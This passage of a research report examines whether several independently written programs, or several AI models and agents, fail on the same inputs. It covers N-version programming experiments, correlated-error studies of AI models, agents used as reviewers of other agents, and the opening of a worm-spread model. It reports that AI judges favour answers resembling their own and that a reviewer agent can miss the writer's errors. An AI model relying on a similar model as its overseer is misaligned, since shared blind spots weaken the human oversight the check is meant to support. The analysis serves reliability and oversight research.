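One of the shared faults was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, which means the chosen point is in the middle, or zero, which means it is at one end. More than one student checked only one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

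However, programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of the programs fail on the same input only eight times.

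Programs with different faults can also fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found programs whose logical errors looked unrelated but whose failures were correlated. They concluded that some special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of a solution. Finding no common mistake in two programs is therefore weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs.

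### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, and from three of his former students. After nearly five years, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that their own experiments had given different results. In one UCLA study, teams wrote six flight-control programs in six languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had counted matching faults instead of simultaneous failures, and so had never tested whether the programs failed independently. They also pointed out that identical faults made up a much larger share of those found after acceptance,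 when testing uncovered five faults, including one identical pair. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that ordinary testing removes mistakes found in one program more easily than mistakes shared by several.

Avizienis also called the students' programming process casual and believed a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. But the students' programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. They said that anyone who thought a stricter process would reduce coincident failures needed to show it in a controlled comparison, and nobody had.

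Another objection was that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for programs to differ, whereas the one for the flight-control study had 64 pages. They answered that theirs was short because they had left out all advice on how to solve the problem. The longer one prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the system could compare the programs as they ran. This is a difficulty for N-version programming, because comparing versions more closely requires them to be more alike.

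Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make *similar* errors. If their errors differ, there is no majority, and the system can report that it has no answer. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure too, because voting is meant to keep a service running. Their definition suits a system that can't stop, while Joseph's suits a pair of programs that stops safely when the two disagree.

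A NASA team led by Dave Eckhardt repeated the test with 20 programs written at four universities and again rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The team included John Kelly, one of the critics.

Knight and Leveson claimed less than many people supposed. They concluded that independence did not hold for this one problem and that nobody should rely on calculations that assume it when lives are at stake, but they did not say that N-version programming was useless. Some of the critics' doubts are still fair, since most of the programmers had little professional experience and the programs averaged only 554 lines. But it is not obvious that professionals would make more varied mistakes. One participant with over ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures were correlated with those of a program written by a student with none.

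### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by teams with no contact can still fail on the same inputs. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a thousand teams each write a program to calculate when a security certificate expires. Nearly all the programs will handle 14 March correctly, but many may get 29 February wrong. If one program fails on a date, that date is probably difficult, so the other programs are more likely to fail on it too.

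Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. For a particular input, two separate teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all the inputs that the system receives gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. An engineer who assumes independence includes only the first term. The variance can't be negative, so in this model the true figure is never lower than the independent one. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice.

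For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on each hard input, and none fail on anything else. The average failure rate is 0.5%. Two versions fail together on 1% × ½ × ½ = 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if failures were independent.

A vote among three versions does not help here, because on a hard input the chance that at least two of the three fail is 3 × (½)² × ½ + (½)³ = ½, the same as for a single version. The voting system therefore also fails on 0.5% of all inputs.

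Whether voting helps depends on how concentrated the failures are. In each row below, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs on average.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Versions failing on a hard input | Two versions fail together | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.56% |
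| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The first row assumes that versions fail independently. Voting reduces failures on inputs where fewer than half of all versions fail, and increases them where more than half do. Adding versions makes the system more likely to adopt the answer most programmers would give, which makes it safer if that answer is right but more likely to fail if it is a common misconception.

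Even moderate differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions a system needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but in this example it takes seventeen. In another example, some inputs cause more than half of all versions to fail, and adding versions beyond seven makes the system slightly less reliable.

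The model does not predict the reliability of a particular system, because measuring θ for an input would take many separately written programs. But it does show that keeping teams apart isn't enough to make their programs fail independently, since the teams still have to solve the same problem.

### Different methods

If the trouble is that every team finds the same inputs hard, a manager can try giving the teams different methods, so that they find different inputs hard. One might use another programming language, algorithm or way of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover this. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that programs written with methods A and B fail on input x, then

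P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose again that each method has trouble with 1% of inputs, and that half its programs fail on each of those. If both methods have trouble with the same inputs, one program from each method will fail together on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If half the hard inputs are common to both, the figure is 0.125%, and if none are, the two programs never fail together. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Negative covariance can only lower that rate to zero, while positive covariance can raise it a hundredfold.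 In practice, an operator gains most by reducing the overlap between hard inputs, whether or not the covariance becomes negative.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors. They call the second case rather contrived and know of no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

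Diverse methods also work better for backups than for votes. When a system works as long as any one of its versions does, under the model it is better to spread the versions evenly over the available methods, if the methods are otherwise equally good. No such rule holds for a majority vote among three versions, and using different methods can even make the result worse. Suppose that, of three hard inputs, programs written with method A always fail on the first and second, those written with B on the second and third, and those written with C on the first and third. A voting system with one program of each kind fails on all three inputs, because two of its programs fail on each one, while a single program fails on only two inputs.

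Littlewood and colleagues add that a second method may be worse than the first. Two programs written with different methods can then fail together more often than two written with the better method. The same risk applies to an operator that chooses a weaker AI model as a second author only because it is different.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming stayed rare outside safety-critical systems because writing several programs cost several times as much as writing one. AI coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents instead of students. *Reliability via N-version programming?* compares the old and new results.

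The researchers gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the attempts passed a 200-case acceptance test. The pass rate was 78% in Python (18 of 23), 74% in Rust (17 of 23) and 57% in Pascal (13 of 23). Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 never produced the required program and five crashed immediately. The agents had no chance to try again.

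All 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently, a difference of 29 standard deviations.

This is 3.7 times the expected number, whereas the students' programs failed together ten times as often as expected. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' programs were closer to independent, because the one very bad program greatly raises the expected number. It failed 10,469 times, so other programs' failures would often have coincided with its own even if they were independent. Without that program, the expected number drops to about 31 and the observed number is still 429, about 14 times as many.

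The ratio also doesn't measure how many programs fail on each input. The Python programs had exactly 419 coincident failures among themselves, as did the Rust programs and the Pascal programs. (*Reliability via N-version programming?* gives slightly higher counts, from 424 to 426, but the pattern is the same.) When the researchers took majority votes in every possible group of three programs, the worst groups also failed on 419 inputs.

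The number recurs because the inputs are the same 419 each time. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on all of them: eight in Rust, five in Python and five in Pascal. Each language has at least two of these programs, so each has the same 419 coincident failures. The total is 429 because one Python program and one Pascal program failed together on ten other inputs. Any group of three that contains two of the 18 gets all 419 inputs wrong. These groups and the ones containing the Python and Pascal pair account exactly for the published result that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never fail.

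In the 1986 experiment, the largest group of programs to fail together was eight of 27, on two inputs. In the new experiment, 18 of 48 programs failed together on 419 inputs.

Most of the failures came from one geometry problem. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, the second circle is much larger. Points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

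Changing the language or the agent system did little to prevent this. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. The figures were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, these changes did not make the agents use different methods, because a Python program and a Rust program can both calculate the wrong circle.

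For two other conditions, the specification did not make clear which of two angles a program should compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the answer when the numbers are rounded. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification, but forty years later its wording led to faults in some programs.

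Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group of three, mostly by removing mistakes that few programs made. Of the 387 failures, about 157 were on the 419 shared inputs and 230 were on other inputs. Voting removed nearly all of the 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts roughly this result. If 37.5% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it about 32% of the time.

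The experiment used one small problem and tried each combination only once, so the exact numbers could easily change in another run. The specification has been public since 1986, so the models may have seen it or other people's solutions in training, which could have made the programs both more reliable and more alike. The results don't cover failures such as lost network connections, which have little to do with a program's code.

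### Several versions or one good one

In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that several ordinary versions of a program could still be a better investment than one excellent version. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his reasoning. Hatton accepted that failures are correlated, but claimed that a vote among three versions would still improve reliability more than spending the same money on a single program. He also thought that the advantage would grow as developers aimed for higher reliability.

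Hatton's argument is plausible because improving one program gets harder over time. Testing usually finds the faults behind frequent failures first, so each later fault is harder to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years. There is also some evidence from outside the classroom. In a 1985 experiment with professional programmers working to commercial standards, a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone.

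The students' programs also support Hatton. On average, a single program failed on about 698 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 37. One program would have to be 19 times as reliable as the average to match this, or 11 times if the worst of the 27 is left out. If the programs had failed independently, a majority vote of three would have failed on only about one input in a million. But Hatton's argument holds as long as writing three programs improves reliability more than spending the same money on one, and few developers could expect to make one program 19 times as reliable by tripling its budget.

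The evidence is weaker for his claim that the advantage of voting grows with reliability. Littlewood and colleagues simulated a better development process by removing the least reliable of the students' programs one at a time. The benefit from voting first fell and then rose, reaching a factor of 92 after they removed fifteen programs. In the NASA experiment, however, the benefit was smallest when single programs were most reliable. Voting cut failures by a factor of 64 when single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only by a factor of about two when they failed on 0.004%. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but together they give no reason to expect that voting always helps reliable programs more than unreliable ones.

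The case for voting is much weaker for the coding agents. Voting reduced average failures by a factor of three, but by only 1.4 if the worst program is left out, so a single program only somewhat better than average would do as well. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex, one of the five agent systems. An operator could not have known this in advance but could have tested for it. A program with the shared circle mistake had only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests, but would have had a 95% chance with 7,150 tests. Agents make it easier to write extra versions, but also to test one version more thoroughly.

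Separate development also has a drawback that Hatton's comparison can leave out. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between its software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise appear in every version.

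Testing one program requires knowing the right answers. The researchers had a trusted program to compare against, but most operators don't. Running several versions can help even when their failures are correlated, because a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. Of the possible groups of three that contain at least one program with the circle mistake, 94% also contain a program without it, so their answers would differ on the 419 inputs. In the other 6%, all three programs have the mistake, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal it.

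Settling these disagreements by majority vote would waste much of the information they provide. In 37% of the groups that disagree, the two programs with the mistake would outvote the correct one. An operator whose agents write three versions of a repair script would do better to run them all on recorded incidents beforehand and have a person examine every case where they differ.

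## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Coding agents running on several AI models repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, and many of their programs still failed on the same inputs. But the experiment covered only one programming problem. Operators often hope that agents from different developers will catch each other's mistakes, and Amazon's Kiro team relies on this when it puts unclear questions to models from three providers. Whether this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

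### When a more accurate shared model gives worse results

Using the most accurate model everywhere can make the overall result worse, even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with a mathematical model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates independently or use an algorithm that is more accurate but would give both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

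For example, suppose one of three candidates is good and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own list puts the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 53%, 29% and 18%.

| Lists the firms use | Chance that a given firm hires the good candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| One uses the algorithm | 43.4% with the algorithm, 40.3% without | 83.7% |
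| Both use the algorithm | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The firm that chooses second bears the loss. When the algorithm's first choice is a poor candidate, its second choice is the good one 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the firm's own list, because that list is made independently of the algorithm's.

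The theorem depends on two conditions. When two independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's list is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own lists are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them worse off in total.

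Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for two firms with one vacancy each and candidates who accept any offer. The conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors. In another, sharing a list makes no difference. It helps in some cases with 15 candidates. The losses in their examples are small, about 4% in one and 0.2% in another. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms, sharing it is better for everyone.

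Later papers also limit the conclusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared algorithm could combine several independent estimates and match or outperform separate algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and found no serious risk to overall welfare.

The theorem is most relevant to agents that divide a list between them, such as two agents that each check one possible cause of an outage. If the first agent picks the wrong cause, the second should assess the remaining causes independently. A model from another developer can do this only if its errors differ from the first model's.

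### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, against 13% by chance. On the second, where each question has three wrong options, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance.

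Pairs from different companies matched only slightly less often. After allowing for accuracy and other traits, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. Accuracy made a larger difference on the second leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched over 13 points more often. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

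Random guessing is a poor baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two absurd ones, two unrelated models that get it wrong will usually both choose the plausible one. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found some in MMLU-Pro, the source of the first leaderboard's questions. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to share an error, and this happens most often with accurate models.

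Grading errors can make models appear to share blind spots that they don't have. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), a website comparing 67 models from 21 providers, originally reported that all 67 had failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. A later audit traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation, such as reference answers that no response could match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy too. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity as

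κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

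The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by κ.

They also asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. An agent that reviews other agents' repairs could have the same bias.

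*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a small comparison of 12 models on commonsense questions, seems to contradict the trend, but its measure of overlap is naturally higher for weak models. The study found the most overlap in failures among the weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, had the most unusual failures. It calculated overlap by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number that at least one failed. If two models fail independently, this ratio is 67% when each fails 80% of questions and 11% when each fails 20%.

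### Forecasts and estimates

Some of the highest error correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concluded that the three models worked like a single oracle with some noise.

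These correlations are not corrected for chance, and they could be high largely because the forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, independently of each other, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, will have errors with a correlation of 0.86 if half the events happen. This is because both forecasters are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro compares the models with human crowds, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared error. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

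*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in rough numerical estimates. Across 105 pairs of small models, the average correlation between errors was 0.83. Very large and very small quantities inflated this figure, but it was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers limited the influence of these extremes and removed the general effect of size. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. Averaging across the models barely changed the shared bias, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if the errors had been independent.

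### Which kind of variety matters

If knowing which company made a model does little to predict its mistakes, an operator needs another way to choose models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one by comparing how 38 models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers from each pair of models together, as in a zip file. Texts with similar patterns compress better together. The researchers also ran the comparison with the characters shuffled to subtract the effects of length and character frequency.

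They then tested whether this measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. To correct for chance, they calculated how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models matched on each question. This was better than assuming random guessing, because a very tempting option no longer counted as evidence that a particular pair was alike. They made no similar correction for differences in difficulty between questions.

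Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, with an average correlation of −0.22. Once the researchers held the compression measure fixed, differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. They also used the measure to choose groups of five models, which gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other equally capable groups.

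The effect is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools. But the measure needs only samples of text, so an operator could use it to shortlist models before testing them on its own incidents.

### Hard questions or related models

The main objection to these measurements is that AI models may fail together because some questions are hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, and not because the AI models are related. Exam designers account for difficulty with an item response model, which uses each question's difficulty and each student's ability to predict how likely the student is to answer correctly. Researchers can treat AI models as the students and check whether two of them fail together more often than predicted. The correlation that remains after accounting for these predictions is called residual correlation.

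Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, applied this method to 395 models and 27,842 questions. Before the adjustment, the median similarity on Goel and colleagues' measure was 0.498. Afterwards, the median residual correlation was −0.018, which is close to zero. The two numbers are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but the result suggests that difficulty explains most of the joint failure.

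In a second test, ten models answered 1,500 new questions, and a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families. Grouping models by their failures did not reproduce the developers' families in either test.

Zinner's analysis deserves some caution. Only about 4% of the possible pairs in the large test had enough questions in common to compare. The study is self-published, with a "Beacon Bot" as co-author, and its public files don't contain enough to reproduce every analysis from the original answers.

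However, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), two of whom had helped write the papers that drew attention to shared errors, independently found much the same effect in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they added question difficulty to the baseline for the kinds of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, the correlations became much smaller, and some turned slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues also showed how this adjustment can hide a real monoculture. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so the method estimates it from the models' answers. If all the models learned the same false claim, they would all fail the questions that depend on it. The method would label those questions as very hard and find no unusual similarity.

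They demonstrated this with 40 income-prediction programs of one type, which should make similar errors because they work in similar ways. When the researchers analysed only these programs, the errors appeared uncorrelated. The similarity became visible only when they added programs of other types, which tended to make errors on different cases. OpenAI's models showed the same pattern when the researchers compared them first with each other and then with models from other companies.

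Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of difficulty and ability can make any pattern of joint failures look independent, so a residual correlation of zero doesn't show that the AI models are unrelated. In the larger leaderboard, with 451 mostly open-weight models, they found two groups that matched the models' origins better than their skills, and concluded that some monoculture was present. They could not tell whether the other leaderboard had any.

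Goel and colleagues argued that difficulty does not explain why better models make more similar mistakes, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. This can be true even if difficulty explains much of the similarity at every level of accuracy. The objection about difficulty is a strong argument against treating a high raw correlation as proof that models are related, but a much weaker reason to expect their failures to be independent.

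### Why shared difficulty still defeats redundancy

Two agents that fail on the same incident give an operator no protection, whatever the reason they fail. In a hypothetical system, one agent writes changes, another reviews them, and one change in ten is tricky. On tricky changes, the writer makes an error 40% of the time and the reviewer misses 70% of those errors. On ordinary changes, the figures are 2% and 10%.

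Overall, the writer makes an error in 5.8% of changes, and the reviewer's average chance of missing one is 16%. Multiplying these gives an expected 0.9% of changes with an error that gets through. The actual figure is 3.0%, because the reviewer is weakest where the writer makes the most errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes this gap with the same kind of covariance that Littlewood and Miller used for separately written programs.

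In this example, the two agents fail independently on any particular change, so a perfect adjustment for difficulty would leave no correlation between their failures. The operator still gets more than three times as many bad changes as the simple calculation predicts.

Ghanem suggests testing a reviewer with errors planted without regard to what the writer finds difficult. If the operator spread them evenly over all changes, this reviewer would miss 16% of the planted errors but 51% of the writer's own. The operator could tell from the gap that there was a problem, but not what caused it.

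The operator's response should still depend on why two agents fail together. If both learned the same false fact, a model with different training may help. If the incident is hard for every model, buying from another developer won't help much, and the operator needs another kind of check, such as a fixed rule, an automatic test or a person.

However, there are few questions that every model gets wrong. After the audit, *CO · FAILURE* found none among its 330 mathematics questions that all 67 models got wrong. A system that picked one model's answer to each question could in principle have got them all right. But the best single model already got 98.8% right, so combining models could add at most 1.2 percentage points on this set. To gain even that, the system would have to pick a model that was right on each question, and majority voting would reject a correct answer that only one model gave.

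### Agents that choose at the same time

Agents can also cause trouble when none of them makes a mistake. If several agents choose at once and need to make different choices, a reasonable choice can become harmful because the others make it too.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 16 models and 301 people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner's answer or avoid matching it.

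| Task | Two people match | Two copies of one model match | Two different models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Avoid matching | 4% | 27% | 8% |

When the models had to differ, pairing different models reduced unwanted matches from 27% to 8%. However, it also made it harder for them to match when they had to agree.

The models seemed to understand the task. When they had to answer differently from their partner, they often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick an obscure answer, but two copies can easily pick the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced unwanted matches by only about two percentage points.

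Telling models to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random worked better, with two copies matching 12% of the time. The main data comes from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied newer models in a task closer to operations. Four copies of a model each decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. Ideally a third of them would take part, and the loss was the squared difference between the actual fraction and a third. If each copy took part at random with a probability of one third, the average loss would be 0.056.

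Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits like those that computer systems attach to requests and incidents. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to use it as a source of randomness without being told to. They treated it as a number and usually took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

This worked well when every copy had its own random identifier, with losses of 0.04 to 0.05. When all four copies received the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with about 20% by chance. The average loss rose to about 0.2, which was nearly four times the loss from independent choices and worse than if nobody had taken part. Each copy still took part about a third of the time, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

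Separate identifiers can also fail. A common type begins with its creation time, so its value is currently low. With these identifiers, more than 90% of the agents took part, and the loss was nearly seven times as large as in the independent case.

Mixing the two companies' models might not have helped. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups, but in a separate comparison with the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced the problem but did not remove it. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better, because the agents followed the number in all 768 answers.

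### A hundred agents and ten spare servers

Economists have long studied this kind of crowding through the El Farol problem, in which people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that in a closely related game, players with identical strategies either fall into repeating cycles or leave capacity unused. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), attendance can settle near the bar's capacity when simple players have varied, uncorrelated strategies.

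Something similar could happen to an online service. Suppose a server fails and a hundred agents, one for each application, have to move their traffic elsewhere. Each application needs one unit of capacity. Ten spare servers can each carry 15 units, so together they have 50% more capacity than the applications need.

If the agents are identical and see the same figures, they all choose the server with the lowest load, which receives 100 units and fails. At the next reading, they all move to another server that is idle. They could overload all ten servers in turn, although nine would be working at any time if each recovered quickly.

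Buying half the agents from another developer would help very little. Even if the second group always chose a different server from the first, two servers would still receive 50 units each. The operator would need at least seven equal groups, each choosing a different server, to keep every server within its limit.

Random choice spreads the load much better, even among identical agents. Each server receives ten units on average, but in slightly over a third of cases at least one receives more than 15. If each server has room for 20 units, the chance that any of them is overloaded falls below 1%. The operator can avoid overload without the extra capacity by numbering the agents and assigning them to servers by last digit, so that each server receives exactly ten units.

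Fixed rules also prevent agents from blocking one another. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents compete for shared resources. With no communication and the default instructions, the group deadlocked, meaning no agent could proceed, in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same Gemini model, deadlock disappeared when the researchers added a paragraph telling all the agents to pick up resources in the same fixed order. A rule that made one agent use the reverse order also worked.

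Similarity helps when agents must make the same choice without communicating, such as which of several database copies is the official one. But even copies of one model matched only 72% of the time in Ballestero and colleagues' test, which is far too low for a database. *Theory of Scene* (2026) also describes identical agents that failed both to divide separate targets among themselves and to meet at shared ones. An operator should therefore record which copy is official, or have one program decide, instead of relying on similar agents to guess alike.

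### From test questions to live systems

Nearly all the measurements of shared errors come from questions with one correct answer, and operations work differs in ways that could make joint failure either more or less common. An agent repairing a server can run commands, see the results and try again, so it may notice errors that it would never discover in an exam. It also has many more actions to choose from than a multiple-choice test has options, so two agents are less likely to make exactly the same wrong repair, although both may still leave the fault in place.

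Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same simulated incidents. The best model found the correct cause at least once in 89% of incidents, in most attempts in 74%, and in every attempt in 51%. Repeating the diagnosis with the same model can therefore correct some errors. In the study of numerical estimates, however, one model's repeated answers varied independently around its typical error on a question, so averaging them removed the variation but left the typical error.

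Agents are also more likely to make the same errors when they share things such as monitoring data and playbooks. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failure more than four times as common. The test was deliberately extreme, and Zinner does not say how often such conflicts occur in practice.

An agent can make a mistake long before it gives an answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) examined failed diagnoses of cloud systems and found agents that misread evidence, continued with an unhelpful search or used tools incorrectly. Comparing only final answers would miss these problems. Two agents might misread a log in the same way but name different causes, and correcting how they read it could fix both diagnoses.

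The exam results are therefore good evidence that an operator should not assume models from different developers fail independently, but they don't measure how often two particular agents will fail on the same incident. The existing repair benchmarks could give a first estimate with little extra work. For example, comparing failures on each of Incident-Arena's 20 tasks would show whether a second developer's agent tends to succeed where the first one fails, although 20 tasks are too few for a precise answer.

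## Does diversity stop an attack that spreads by itself?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Each computer it infects starts attacking others, so one intrusion can become hundreds of thousands within a day. Diversity ought to be especially useful against worms, because a computer that a worm can't infect also can't pass it on. How much diversity helps depends on how fast the worm spreads and how quickly people or agents clean the infected computers.

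### How a worm grows

The standard model comes from Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, who studied Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Each infected machine tried internet addresses at random. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, then

da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start. The factor (1 − a) accounts for the growing share of attempts that hit machines that already have the worm. Growth is exponential at first and levels off as *a* approaches 1. K depends on how many addresses an infected machine tries per hour and on the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. Halving the number of vulnerable machines therefore halves K.

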